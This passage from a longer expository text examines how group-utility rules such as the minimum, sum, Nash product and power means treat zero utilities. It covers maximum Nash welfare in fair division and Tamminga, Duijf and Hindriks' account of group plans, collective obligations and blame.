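This derivation uses only the convention that a group of one has its member's utility. It holds however the pair's utility depends on the members' utilities, and even if it doesn't depend on them, so replacing the minimum or the sum with another formula can't help. Both conditions can hold only in games like Hi-Lo, where the agents' zeros always coincide.

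No rule that is zero-preserving in every game can also satisfy strong Pareto. In a zero-preserving game, a pair of agents with utilities (0, 1) has a group utility of 0, and so does a pair with (0, 2), even though the second profile is better for one agent and worse for neither.

The converse condition follows from strong Pareto if we also assume that a group has zero utility when all its members do. Any other profile of non-negative utilities gives someone more than zero and nobody less, so the group's utility must be positive. The group therefore has zero utility only when every member does, and then every subgroup has zero utility too.

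### The Nash product

The Nash product, which came up in the experiments on compromise, multiplies the members' utilities:

$$u_G(a)=\prod_{i\in G}u_i(a).$$

It is named after John Nash, who used the product in his work on bargaining. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, place it between the sum and the minimum. The sum ranks (4, 4) and (2, 6) equally, but as Endriss points out, the product ranks the equal profile higher, by 16 to 12. But the product can also rank a profile higher when its worst-off agent has less. It ranks (2, 10) above (3, 4), by 20 to 12, while the minimum ranks (3, 4) higher.

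A product is zero exactly when at least one of its factors is zero. With non-negative utilities, the product is therefore zero in the same cases as the minimum, so it is always zero-preserving but can fail the converse condition. In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, the pair's product is 12 if $i$ shares and 0 otherwise.

A group can use a zero-preserving measure such as the product without giving its worst-off member the absolute priority that the minimum does. But if any member has zero utility, the product is zero, just as the minimum is, however much the others have. The product therefore ranks (0.01, 0.01), which scores 0.0001, above (0, 1,000), which scores 0.

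When two groups differ in size, which one has the higher product can depend on the unit of utility. A newcomer with a utility of 0.5 halves the product if nobody else is affected. In a unit one tenth as large, the same newcomer has a utility of 5 and multiplies the product by five. The geometric mean, which is the $|G|$-th root of the product, avoids this problem. A newcomer raises it exactly when their utility is above the group's current geometric mean, whatever the unit. The geometric mean is zero for the same groups as the product.

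Two formulas can rank profiles identically but equal zero in different cases, so knowing which profiles a group prefers isn't enough to tell whether a game is zero-preserving. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, note that maximising the product of the utilities is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms. But if two members have utilities of 2 and 1/2, the logarithms add up to 0, although neither member is at zero. If one member has a utility of 0, the sum is minus infinity when it should be 0. A group of two or more that used this sum as its utility would therefore fail both conditions.

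### Power means

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to a single family, the power means. For an exponent $t$ other than 0, the power mean of a group's utilities is

$$M_t=\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}u_i(a)^t\right)^{1/t}.$$

With $t=1$ this is the average. As $t$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as $t$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) measures welfare with this family, which ranges from the minimum to the average.

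If $t$ is negative and someone has utility 0, the formula divides by zero. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020), a book about measuring biological diversity, sets the mean to 0 in this case and shows that no other value keeps the mean continuous. With $t=-1$, the mean of 10 and 0.01 is about 0.02, and it approaches 0 as the lower number does.

How a rule in this family treats zeros depends on whether its exponent $t$ is positive. If $t$ is positive, $u_i^t$ is zero when $u_i$ is zero and positive otherwise, so the mean is zero only if every member has zero. These rules always satisfy the converse condition, as the average does. If $t$ is zero or negative, a single zero makes the mean zero, so these rules are always zero-preserving, as the minimum is.

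The change at exponent 0 is gradual in one respect. If $i$ gives, the pair's utility for a positive exponent is

$$M_t(0,10)=10\times 2^{-1/t},$$

which is 5 for $t=1$, 2.5 for $t=1/2$ and about 0.01 for $t=0.1$. It gets as close to zero as we like but reaches zero only when $t$ does. A pair that used an exponent of 0.1 would regard giving as almost worthless, and its game would still not be zero-preserving.

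The pair's best action changes at a different exponent: sharing becomes better than giving once $t$ falls below about 0.66. Between 0 and 0.66, the pair should share, as under maximin, but when $i$ gives, $i$'s zero utility doesn't make the pair's utility zero. Two rules can therefore give the same best action in this game even if only one of them preserves zero.

With an exponent of 0 or below, a group can't soften the effect of one member's zero by giving that member less weight. Leinster considers weighted means of the numbers 0 and 1. For these exponents, the mean is 0 if the 0 has any weight, even one in a million, and jumps to 1 when its weight is exactly 0.

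A single zero also makes the product insensitive to changes in the other members' utilities. Cousins notes that power means with exponents below 1 rise when a transfer makes utilities more equal, except around zero. For example, suppose three members have utilities of 0, 2 and 8, and the third gives 3 to the second, leaving 0, 5 and 5. The product is 0 before and after the transfer, while the power mean with exponent 1/2 rises from 2 to about 2.2.

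### The maximum and the median

The maximum, which Endriss calls "elitist" social welfare, makes a group's utility that of its best-off member. Endriss observes that it can suit a group that needs only one member to reach a goal, though it sounds like a poor measure of fairness. With non-negative utilities, the maximum is zero only when everyone has zero, so, like the sum, it satisfies the converse condition but can fail zero-preservation.

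The median can fail both conditions. Endriss defines it as the middle utility in an ordered list, or the lower of the two middle ones if the number of agents is even. If three agents have utilities 0, 5 and 5, the median is 5 although the first agent is at zero, so the game is not zero-preserving. If they have 0, 0 and 5, the median is 0 although the third agent isn't at zero, so the converse condition fails. For two agents, this median is the same as the minimum, so it can fail zero-preservation only in groups of three or more.

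The table covers games of any size with non-negative utilities.

| Rule | Group utility is zero when | Pair's utility if $i$ gives | Zero-preserving? | Converse condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | at least one member has zero | 0 | Always | Not always |
| Product | at least one member has zero | 0 | Always | Not always |
| Power mean, exponent 0 or below | at least one member has zero | 0 | Always | Not always |
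| Sum | every member has zero | 10 | Not always | Always |
| Average | every member has zero | 5 | Not always | Always |
| Power mean, exponent above 0 | every member has zero | $10\times 2^{-1/t}$ | Not always | Always |
| Maximum | every member has zero | 10 | Not always | Always |
| Median | at least half the members have zero | 0 | Not always | Not always |

### What goes wrong with negative utilities

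If two members have utilities of −5 and 5, their sum and average are 0 although neither member is at zero, so the converse condition fails for the sum and average. If one member is at −3 and another is at 0, the minimum for the pair is −3, so the minimum no longer preserves the second member's zero.

In some problems, no utility is positive, as when a group decides where to build a facility and each agent's utility is minus the distance from home to the facility. Zero is then the highest possible utility, and the minimum and the maximum swap properties. The maximum is zero-preserving because it is zero if at least one agent lives at the site. The minimum satisfies the converse condition because it is zero only if everyone lives there. The sum and the average still satisfy the converse condition, because non-positive numbers add up to zero only if each is zero.

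The product remains zero-preserving whatever the signs of the utilities, because it is zero only when one of its factors is zero. But it gives (−2, −3) the same score as (2, 3). *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) restricts the Nash objective to non-negative utilities for this kind of reason. Most power means are undefined for negative utilities, since they would involve operations such as taking the square root of a negative number.

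A rule that preserves zero for both negative and positive utilities violates even the weakest Pareto condition, which requires only that the group be better off when every member is. Such a rule assigns a group utility of 0 to a pair of agents with utilities (−5, 0) and also to a pair with (0, 5), although both agents are better off in the second case.

The converse condition has a similar problem. A continuous rule violates it if the rule gives a pair positive utility at (5, 5) and negative utility at (−5, −5). If the first agent's utility falls gradually from 5 to −5, and then the second's does the same, the pair's utility must pass through zero, but the two agents are never at zero together. Adding a constant to everyone's utility can remove the negative numbers, but it also changes which profiles contain a zero.

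### When a zero is unavoidable

The case for the product rule is unusually strong when the goods to be divided are indivisible. An agent envies another if it would rather have the other's goods than its own. When two people want the same painting, one of them will be envious, so researchers often settle for a weaker requirement than no envy at all. A division is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

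Suppose two agents must divide four identical goods. Each good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, and the values add up. The sum of utilities is highest when agent 2 gets everything, but agent 1 would then envy agent 2 even if we removed one good. The minimum is highest when agent 1 gets three goods and agent 2 gets one, which gives each a utility of 3. Agent 2 would then envy agent 1 even if we removed one of agent 1's goods, because agent 2 values the remaining two at 6. If agent 1 gets $k$ goods, the product of utilities is $3k(4-k)$, which is highest when each agent gets two, so neither envies the other. The factor of 3 doesn't affect the best $k$, because multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive constant never changes the ranking of allocations by product.

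Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this works in general when the values of separate goods add up. If everyone can get something they value, every division with the highest product is envy-free up to one good, as well as Pareto efficient. To see why, suppose $i$ would still envy $j$ after the removal of any one good. Among the goods in $j$'s bundle that $i$ values, pick the one with the lowest ratio of $j$'s value to $i$'s value, and move it to $i$. If $i$'s utility rises by a proportion $q$, then $j$'s falls by a proportion of less than $q/(1+q)$. The product therefore rises by a factor of more than

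$$(1+q)\left(1-\frac{q}{1+q}\right)=1,$$

so it wasn't at its highest to begin with.

Yuen and Suksompong show that the product is essentially the only rule with this guarantee among those that maximise a function of the agents' utilities, if the function is continuous and strictly increasing for positive utilities. In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) strengthen the result by showing that no other such rule works even if we may remove any fixed number of goods to end the envy, and even if all the goods are identical. The example above suggests why allowing more removals doesn't help the minimum. With 40 goods, maximising the minimum gives 30 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, who would still be envious if we removed 19 of agent 1's goods.

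Both theorems imply that a rule with the guarantee must rank every profile in which all agents have positive utility above every profile in which someone has zero. For example, it must rank (1, 1) above (0, 1,000). If we raise the zero slightly to get (0.0005, 1,000), the product is 0.5, so the rule ranks this profile below (1, 1), whose product is 1. Since (0, 1,000) is no better for anyone than (0.0005, 1,000), it can't rank higher. This gives a fairness argument for letting one member's zero outweigh any gain to the others, at least when dividing goods. The ranking requirement is still weaker than zero-preservation, because a rule could put all profiles with a zero at the bottom without giving each of them a group utility of zero.

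The guarantee described so far depends on everyone being able to get something. In the example that illustrated leximin, three agents divide two goods, $r_1$ and $r_2$, worth 5 and 3 to agent 1, 4 and 2 to agent 2, and 2 and 6 to agent 3. Suppose now that each agent values the two goods together at the sum of their separate values. Every division leaves at least one agent with nothing, so the product, like the minimum, is always 0 and gives no guidance.

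Caragiannis and colleagues solve this in two stages. They first find a largest possible set of agents who can all have positive utility at once, and then divide the goods among these agents so that the product of *their* utilities is as high as possible. Here any two agents form such a set:

| Agents who get a good | Best division between them | Product of their utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $r_2$ to agent 1, $r_1$ to agent 2 | 12 |
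| 1 and 3 | $r_1$ to agent 1, $r_2$ to agent 3 | 30 |
| 2 and 3 | $r_1$ to agent 2, $r_2$ to agent 3 | 24 |

The method may start from any of the three pairs, and the guarantees hold for each. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) also compares the products of different sets of agents, and this comparison selects agents 1 and 3.

An agent who gets nothing can't have a serious complaint. Suppose it would envy another agent even after the removal of a good that the other agent values. The other agent must then have a second good that the envious agent wants. Moving that good would give the envious agent something and leave the other with positive utility, so the first stage didn't find a largest possible set of agents with positive utility. The same reasoning shows that, in a group of $n$, an agent left with nothing can want at most $n-1$ of the goods. So if it had divided all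 the goods into $n$ bundles and taken the last one left, it could still have ended up with nothing it wants.

An allocation can maximise the number of agents with something they value and still fail a stricter requirement, that envy should end *whichever* single good we remove from the envied agent's bundle. In an example from *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), agents 1 and 2 want only the first of three goods. If agent 1 gets the first two goods and agent 3 gets the third, two agents have something they value, which is the most possible. But agent 2 still envies agent 1 after we remove the second good.

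Caragiannis and colleagues think that cases where somebody must get nothing are very unlikely in practice. But in such a case, a group that needs a utility value as well as a chosen division must still decide which value to use. In the division that gives $r_1$ to agent 1 and $r_2$ to agent 3, the product for the two agents with goods is 30. If the group uses 30 as the utility of all three, the game is not zero-preserving, because agent 2 has zero. The group can avoid this by keeping the plain product as its utility, which is 0 for every division, and using the two stages only to break ties.

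## Why does a group plan need zeros to be preserved?

A group can know what is best for it and still fail to do it, because its members act separately. Tamminga and Duijf use zero-preservation to show that a public agreement on a plan gives every member and every subgroup a reason to follow it.

### What a group ought to do

The members of a group $G$ control their own actions but not those of outsiders. A group action $a_G$ consists of one action for each member, and together with the outsiders' actions $c$ it makes up an action profile $(a_G,c)$. One group action dominates another if it is at least as good for the group whatever the outsiders do, and better in at least one case:

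$$u_G(a_G,c)\ge u_G(b_G,c)\ \text{ for every } c,\ \text{ with } > \text{ for at least one } c.$$

A group action is optimal if no other action available to the group dominates it. If the group has finitely many actions, at least one is optimal. If the group includes everybody, there are no outsiders, so the optimal actions are those with the highest group utility.

A group fulfils its collective obligation if it performs one of its optimal group actions, and an agent fulfils her individual obligation if she performs an action that is optimal for her as a group of one. In the game where agent $i$ can give, share or keep, with utilities (0, 10), (3, 4) and (5, 0), $i$'s individual obligation is to keep. The pair's collective obligation is to give under the sum or the average, and to share under the minimum. In either case, $i$ cannot both fulfil her individual obligation and do her part for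 the pair.

This is a cooperation game, in which each group has its own utility function. In a coordination game, one standard applies to all groups, and every profile has a value of 1 if it is ideal and 0 if it is not. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) give an example in *The irreducibility of collective obligations* in which a person is drowning off a beach. Angela and Bob will save him if they both swim out or both take a motorised dinghy, but not if one swims and the other takes the boat.

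| | Bob swims | Bob takes the boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Angela swims** | 1 | 0 |
| **Angela takes the boat** | 0 | 1 |

Neither of Angela's actions dominates the other, so she fulfils her individual obligation whatever she does. But the pair must make sure their actions match.

In a coordination game, a group and one of its subgroups never have contradictory obligations. If the subgroup's part in an optimal group action is not optimal for the subgroup, we can replace it with one that dominates it and is optimal for the subgroup. Because both groups use the same standard, the new group action does at least as well as the old one in every case, so it is still optimal for the group. Some optimal group action is therefore always optimal for the subgroup too. This argument fails in the game of giving, sharing and keeping, because what is better for $i$ can be worse for the pair.

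Groups that merely overlap can have contradictory obligations even in a coordination game. In another version of the rescue, Angela and Bob can save the man by swimming, or Bob can go out in the dinghy with Charlotte, a weak swimmer who is the only one able to operate it. As a group, Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to, and Bob cannot do his part in both rescues. The group of all three has no obligation either way, since both rescues work.

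### Which plans coordinate a group?

A group plan $P$ is a non-empty set of group actions, and by adopting it, the members agree to perform one of them. A member fulfils her member obligation if she does her part in any group action in the plan.

A good plan is optimal and interchangeable. It is optimal if it contains only optimal group actions. It is interchangeable if, whenever each member does her part in some group action in the plan, possibly a different one for each member, the resulting combination is also in the plan.

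Suppose Angela and Bob agree to save the man "by swimming or by boat". Both group actions in this plan are optimal, but the plan isn't interchangeable. If Angela swims while Bob takes the boat, each has done something the plan allows, but the man drowns. Tamminga and Hindriks call interchangeable plans "closed" and trace the idea to a 1951 paper by John Nash. They define interchangeability by swapping one member's action at a time, but repeated swaps produce every possible combination of the members' allowed actions. An interchangeable plan therefore amounts to a separate list of allowed actions for each member, who can choose from her list without knowing what the others choose.

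A plan with only one group action is interchangeable, so a group can always make a good plan by picking one of its optimal actions. If every member then follows the plan, the group performs an optimal action and fulfils its collective obligation.

An agent can fulfill an individual obligation while violating a member obligation, or the reverse. If Angela and Bob have agreed to swim and Angela takes the boat, she breaks the plan, although taking the boat was optimal for her before the agreement. Conversely, suppose either of them could save the man alone, Angela by swimming and Bob by boat, and they agree that Bob will go and Angela will stay ashore. Angela follows the plan by staying, but if we ignore the plan, swimming is her only optimal action because it saves the man whatever Bob does.

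### What the agreement changes

Tamminga and Duijf represent the public adoption of a plan as a change to the game. If a profile includes a group action that is not in the plan, the utility of every group becomes 0 there. All other utilities stay the same. For every group $F$, the new utility is

$$u'_F(a)=\begin{cases}u_F(a) & \text{if } a_G\in P,\\ 0 & \text{if } a_G\notin P.\end{cases}$$

Utilities are still never negative, so the update gives forbidden profiles the lowest possible value. The update also works with the minimum, the sum and the average, because all three are 0 when every member's utility is 0.

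After the update, a member gets 0 whatever she does if another member breaks the plan, so those cases can't make one of her actions better than another. She can therefore compare her actions as if everyone else were following the plan. She also gets 0 in every case if she performs an action that isn't on her own list.

When Angela and Bob have agreed to swim, only the profile where both swim keeps its value of 1, and swimming becomes Angela's only optimal action. When they have agreed that Bob will swim alone, staying ashore becomes her only optimal action, although it was not optimal before.

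The updated numbers no longer measure how good the outcomes are. If Angela and Bob both took the boat after agreeing to swim, the man would survive, but the profile would have a value of 0. If $i$ agreed to share and then kept everything, she would still have whatever the original 5 stood for. The update assumes that an agreement takes forbidden profiles out of consideration, so it can't show that selfish people will keep their word. We can still ask whether members have a reason to follow the plan if an agreement does have this effect.

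For coordination games with at least one ideal profile, the answer is yes. By Tamminga and Duijf's Theorem 1, once a group $G$ has adopted a good plan, the optimal actions of each subgroup $F$ are exactly its parts in the plan. If we write $P_F$ for the set of these parts and $\text{Optimal}'(F)$ for the subgroup's optimal actions after the update, then

$$\text{Optimal}'(F)=P_F .$$

To see why every action in $P_F$ is optimal, suppose that after the update some action $b_F$ dominates an action $a_F$ in $P_F$. Then in some case $b_F$ leads to an ideal profile and $a_F$ does not. Let $e$ be what the rest of $G$ does in that case. The ideal profile has a value of 1 after the update, so the group action $(b_F,e)$ must be in the plan. By interchangeability, $(a_F,e)$ is in the plan too. The update leaves the values of both group actions unchanged, so $(b_F,e)$ already dominated $(a_F,e)$ before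 the update. This contradicts the assumption that the plan contains only optimal group actions.

Members follow the plan because of the other half of the theorem, that an optimal action must be in $P_F$. This half also holds in many cooperation games.

### The proof for groups with their own utilities

Observation 7 in Tamminga and Duijf's paper covers cooperation games that are zero-preserving, so that a zero for any subgroup implies a zero for every group that contains it. If $G$ adopts a good plan in such a game, every action that is optimal for a subgroup $F$ after the update belongs to the plan:

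$$\text{Optimal}'(F)\subseteq P_F .$$

The proof relies on the fact that if a group has positive utility at some profile, each of its optimal actions leads to positive utility in at least one case. This is because an action that always led to 0 would be dominated by any action that sometimes led to more.

Suppose that $G$ has positive utility at some profile. The argument then has four steps:

1. The plan contains only optimal actions of $G$, so by the fact about dominance, there is an allowed profile $a$ with $u_G(a)>0$.
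2. The game is zero-preserving, so $u_F(a)$ can't be 0, because $u_G(a)$ would then be 0 too. Hence $u_F(a)>0$.
3. The update doesn't change utilities at allowed profiles, so $u'_F(a)>0$.
4. Now apply the fact about dominance to $F$ in the updated game. Each optimal action of $F$ leads to positive utility at some profile. This profile must be allowed, because $F$ has 0 at all the forbidden ones, so the action is $F$'s part in a group action from the plan.

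Only step 2 needs zero-preservation, to infer a positive utility for the subgroup from a positive utility for the group. The converse condition would not help there, because it supports the inference from subgroup to group.

The group needs interchangeability when its members act, although the four steps don't use it. Suppose each member picks an action that is optimal by her own updated utility alone. By Observation 7, she does her part in *some* group action from the plan, and interchangeability ensures that the members' parts combine into a group action that is also in the plan. The group then fulfils its collective obligation without anyone having to predict what the others will do.

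The updated game is also zero-preserving, because allowed profiles keep their utilities and every group gets utility 0 at all other profiles. A subgroup can therefore adopt a more detailed plan within the first plan, and the same argument applies.

The argument requires that $G$ can reach a positive utility. Suppose $i$ has only two actions, which lead to utilities (0, 10) and (0, 5). Under the minimum, the pair's utility is 0 in both cases, so both actions are optimal and the pair could adopt either as its plan. The game is zero-preserving, but $i$ gets 0 whether or not she follows the plan.

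### Why the sum can leave a member without a reason

In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, both the pair's best action and the agreement's effect on $i$ depend on the rule.

| Action of $i$ | $i$'s utility before any plan | Sum | $i$'s utility after a plan to give | Minimum | $i$'s utility after a plan to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
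| Keep | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pair's utility is the sum, the only good plan is to give. The update reduces $i$'s utility for both sharing and keeping to 0, the same as her utility for giving. All three actions are now optimal for her, so the plan removes her reason to keep, which used to be her only optimal action, but gives her no reason to comply. The average leads to the same plan and result.

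If the pair's utility is the minimum of the two agents' utilities, the only good plan is to share. After the update, $i$ gets 3 from sharing and 0 from anything else, so sharing is her only optimal action.

The sum doesn't make the game zero-preserving, so step 2 of the proof fails. The group's positive utility at the allowed profile doesn't imply a positive utility for $i$. The sum does satisfy the converse condition, so that condition cannot replace zero-preservation.

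The failure disappears if $i$ gets more than zero. If giving left her with 0.01, it would be her only optimal action after the update, even though she could have kept 5. The result therefore gives only limited support to the minimum, because a group that maximises the sum can still require a large sacrifice from a member as long as the plan doesn't leave her with zero.

The failure also depends on the update assigning forbidden profiles a value of 0, which here equals the utility $i$ gets from following the plan. Adding 1 to all the individual utilities before the agreement would break the tie.

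### A weaker condition that is enough

Zero-preservation applies to every profile and every group, but the proof uses it at only one allowed profile. We can drop it if we instead assume the result of step 2, that *some allowed profile gives $F$ positive utility*. Steps 3 and 4 then work as before.

This condition is also necessary if the plan forbids any of $F$'s actions. If $F$'s utility is 0 at every allowed profile, the update makes it 0 everywhere, so all of $F$'s actions are optimal, including the forbidden ones.

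The weaker condition can hold in games that are not zero-preserving. Suppose $i$ and $j$ can each work or rest, and an outsider then decides who gets the proceeds. If both work, their utilities are (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on the outsider. If either rests, both get 1. Under the sum, the pair gets 10 if both work and 2 otherwise, so the plan is for both to work. The game isn't zero-preserving, because one worker gets 0 while the pair gets 10. But each worker has positive utility at one of the two allowed profiles. After the update, $i$ gets 10 from working if $j$ works and the outsider favours her, and always gets 0 from resting, so working is her only optimal action.

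Under the sum and the average, we only need to check the condition for individual members. If a member has positive utility at an allowed profile, so does every subgroup she belongs to, because the others' utilities can't be negative. This step uses the converse condition. Different members may have positive utility at different profiles, as $i$ and $j$ do in the example. A group that maximises the sum therefore gives everyone a reason to follow its plan unless the plan restricts some member who has zero utility at every allowed profile.

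Under the minimum, checking that each agent can get positive utility doesn't show that a group can. If a plan allows only the utility profiles (10, 0) and (0, 10), each agent has positive utility in one of them, but the pair's minimum is 0 in both. This problem can't arise for a good plan if the group adopting it can reach a positive minimum, because the plan must then allow some profile where every member has positive utility. Every subgroup's minimum is also positive at that profile.

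### When a plan allows more than is best for a member

In coordination games, a subgroup's optimal actions after the update are exactly its parts in the plan. Observation 7 is the weaker claim that every optimal action belongs to the plan. Tamminga and Duijf's game $S_4$ shows that an action in the plan need not be optimal. Each cell lists the utilities of $i$, $j$ and the pair, in that order, and the pair's utility is the minimum of the other two.

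| | $j$ plays left | $j$ plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **$i$ plays top** | 3, 4, **3** | 0, 1, **0** |
| **$i$ plays bottom** | 4, 3, **3** | 2, 5, **2** |

The pair has its highest utility, 3, when $j$ plays left, whatever $i$ does. Suppose the pair adopts the plan that allows both of these profiles, so that $j$ must play left and $i$ can choose. This plan is optimal and interchangeable. After the update, the utilities are:

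| | $j$ plays left | $j$ plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **$i$ plays top** | 3, 4, **3** | 0, 0, **0** |
| **$i$ plays bottom** | 4, 3, **3** | 0, 0, **0** |

Left is now $j$'s only optimal action, as the plan requires. But $i$ gets 4 from bottom and 3 from top if $j$ plays left, and 0 from both if $j$ plays right. Bottom therefore dominates top, so the plan includes top even though it isn't optimal for $i$.

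The proof for coordination games doesn't work here because $i$'s gain of 1 isn't a gain for the pair. In a coordination game, any improvement for $i$ would also improve the group action, so the original group action could not have been optimal.

This does not harm the pair, whose utility is 3 whichever action $i$ chooses. Without a plan, bottom was already $i$'s only optimal action, and $j$'s best reply to it was right, which would have left the pair with 2. The agreement raises this to 3 by moving $j$ from right to left. It leaves $i$ free to act in her own interest or in $j$'s. If she plays top, she fulfils her member obligation and gives up 1 so that $j$ gets 4 instead of 3.

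### Who is to blame when the group fails?

Tamminga and Hindriks hold that an agent is blameworthy only if she has failed to fulfil an obligation, and that a group is blameworthy only if it has failed to fulfil a collective one. Failure alone isn't enough for blame, because the agent or group may have a justification or an excuse.

If a group with a good plan doesn't perform an optimal action, at least one member must have broken the plan, and the group would have fulfilled its obligation if everyone had followed it. Neither has to be true if the plan isn't interchangeable. When Angela and Bob agree to save the man "by swimming or by boat" and he drowns because they chose differently, both have followed the plan, and the mistake was adopting it.

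If the condition for Observation 7 also holds, the member who broke the plan did something that wasn't optimal for her in the updated game, so she failed to fulfil her individual obligation as well as her member obligation. In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, suppose the pair uses the minimum and agrees to share, but $i$ keeps everything. Then the pair has failed, and $i$ has failed in both obligations.

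Under the sum, $i$ can break the plan to give without violating an individual obligation. If she keeps everything, the pair has 5 when it could have had 10, but all her actions were optimal for her after the update. We can criticise her for breaking the agreement, but not for violating an individual obligation it created, because it created none. This is a practical reason to care about zeros, because without a positive utility at some allowed profile, a group obligation may have no counterpart in what its members individually ought to do.

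A member's failure doesn't always make the group fail. Suppose Angela and Bob agree to swim but both take the boat. Neither fulfils their member obligation, but they save the man, so the pair fulfils its collective obligation. Nobody can then be blamed for a collective failure, although each risked the man's life by breaking the agreement.

### What the theory assumes about agreement

The members must be able to talk to one another and agree on a plan. Tamminga and Hindriks also assume that the plan becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the group has adopted it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Each member can then act at once and unconditionally, expecting the others to do their parts.

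This makes the problem easier than the one that theories of team reasoning usually address, in which players choose without communicating. A public plan can also settle which of two equally good options the group will take, which team reasoning can't do alone. If Angela and Bob each work out what is best for the pair, they find two equally good answers and still have to guess which one the other will act on, unless they have agreed to swim.

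The theory explains less about how a group comes to agree. In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, $i$ can get 5 by refusing any plan, compared with 3 if she agrees to share and 0 if she agrees to give. Zero-preservation doesn't give her a reason to agree, because the update applies only once she has. If $i$ ought to agree, the reason must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the collective obligation itself. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that people who adopt a plan for a morally significant purpose are obliged to contribute to it. They also mention Virginia Held's view that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. In Held's example, five bystanders in a subway car watch someone being strangled.

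### Are collective obligations really obligations of individuals?

Tamminga and Hindriks, who extend the theory of plans in coordination games, argue that a statement about what a group ought to do is not equivalent to a set of statements about what each member ought to do, even though a group in this theory is just a set of agents.

Collective obligations do not imply individual ones. When Angela and Bob must choose the same way of reaching the man, the pair ought to see to it that he survives, because he survives under each of their optimal group actions. But Angela does not have this obligation individually, because neither of her actions ensures his survival.

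Individual obligations do not imply collective ones either. When Angela and Bob could each save the man alone, Angela's only optimal action is to swim. But the pair isn't obliged to see to it that Angela swims, because Bob could swim instead.

Comparing two rescues also shows the gap. In the first, Angela and Bob must choose the same means, and in the second, one must swim while the other brings the boat. Both of Angela's actions are optimal for her in each rescue, and so are both of Bob's for him. A list of their individually optimal actions would therefore be the same for both rescues, even though the pair ought to choose the same action in the first and different actions in the second.

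An individualist can reply that member obligations fill the gap, because individuals are the ones who have them, and if everyone fulfils them under a good plan, the group fulfils its obligation. Tamminga and Hindriks answer that this implication holds only for interchangeable plans, and that its converse fails. A group can fulfil its obligation even when every member breaks the plan, as when Angela and Bob both take the boat after agreeing to swim. They add that members must work out what the group ought to do before they can know their own parts, so a member obligation always refers to a group.

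An individualist could dispute that last point by saying that a group's optimal actions are defined by what individuals do and how good the results are, so "group" is only shorthand. The logical argument is stronger but narrower. It shows that we can't replace collective obligations with *individual obligations*, but we might still be able to describe them in other terms that mention only individuals.

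Whether a translation exists, then, depends on which terms the individualist may use. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte (2020) study this question in *Expressivity results for deontic logics of collective agency*. Their formal language can express what individuals and groups bring about, what they ought to bring about, and which actions are admissible for them. The paper divides this language into 27 smaller ones, each with only some of these resources, and compares what they can express. If a language without collective obligations could express everything that a language with them can, there would be a case for reduction. Otherwise, the individualist would need a richer vocabulary.

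Philosophers also disagree about which sets of people can have a collective obligation. Tamminga and Hindriks allow any random collection. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, require each person to be able to see the situation from the group's perspective and to have at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. They too consider collective obligations irreducible, on the grounds that such an obligation doesn't imply that any individual is obliged to contribute. Tamminga and Hindriks hold that a collective obligation leads to obligations for the members, but only through a plan that specifies what each member should do.

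## What must be measurable for a rule, and for its zero, to make sense?

The examples so far have assumed that a utility of 5 represents the same amount for every agent and that zero is the worst anyone can do, but no rule needs all of this. The sum requires comparing one agent's gains with another's losses. The minimum requires knowing who is worse off, and the product requires knowing where each agent's zero is.

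### Changing an agent's scale

If an agent's utilities represent only its preferences between lotteries, we can choose their zero and unit freely, just as we can give the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The group's choice should then not depend on which scale we use for each agent.

Suppose agent $i$ can give, share or keep, and the utilities of $i$ and $j$ are (0, 10) for giving, (3, 4) for sharing and (5, 0) for keeping. The sums are 10, 7 and 5, so giving ranks first and keeping last. If we multiply $i$'s utilities by 5 and leave $j$'s alone, the sums become 10, 19 and 25, and the ranking reverses. The sum therefore makes sense only if the two agents' units are comparable.

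Adding 10 to $i$'s original utilities gives (10, 10), (13, 4) and (15, 0). Every sum rises by 10, so giving still has the highest sum. But sharing used to have the highest minimum, by 3 to 0, and now giving does, by 10 to 4. Using the minimum therefore requires utility levels that are comparable between agents.

Multiplying $i$'s utilities by 5 didn't affect the minimum's choice, but only because giving and keeping each leave someone with zero. The same change turns (3, 4) and (2, 6) into (15, 4) and (10, 6), so the second profile now has the higher minimum instead of the first. A change that preserves the order of all the numbers, such as replacing every utility with its square root, never affects the minimum's choice, so sharing still has the highest minimum. The sum's choice does change, to sharing, because the sums for giving, sharing and keeping become about 3.2, 3.7 and 2.2.

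Changing an agent's unit of utility doesn't affect how the product ranks profiles, but moving the zero can. The product ranks (3, 4) above (1, 10), by 12 to 10. If we add 1 to both agents' utilities, the profiles become (4, 5) and (2, 11), and the second ranks higher, by 22 to 20.

For a fixed group with non-negative utilities, the effects on each rule's ranking are:

| Change of scale | Minimum | Sum | Product |
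|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add the same constant to everyone's utilities | No effect | No effect | Can change it |
| Add a different constant for each agent | Can change it | No effect | Can change it |
| Multiply by a different positive number for each agent | Can change it | Can change it | No effect |
| Apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities | No effect | Can change it | Can change it |

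The average ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when membership is fixed. When people can join, the sum also needs a fixed zero. Admitting Pat, who had 6, raised the four partners' sum from 40 to 46. If we subtract 7 from everyone's utility, the partners have 3 each and Pat has −1, so admitting Pat lowers the sum from 12 to 11. The average falls by 0.8 on either scale.

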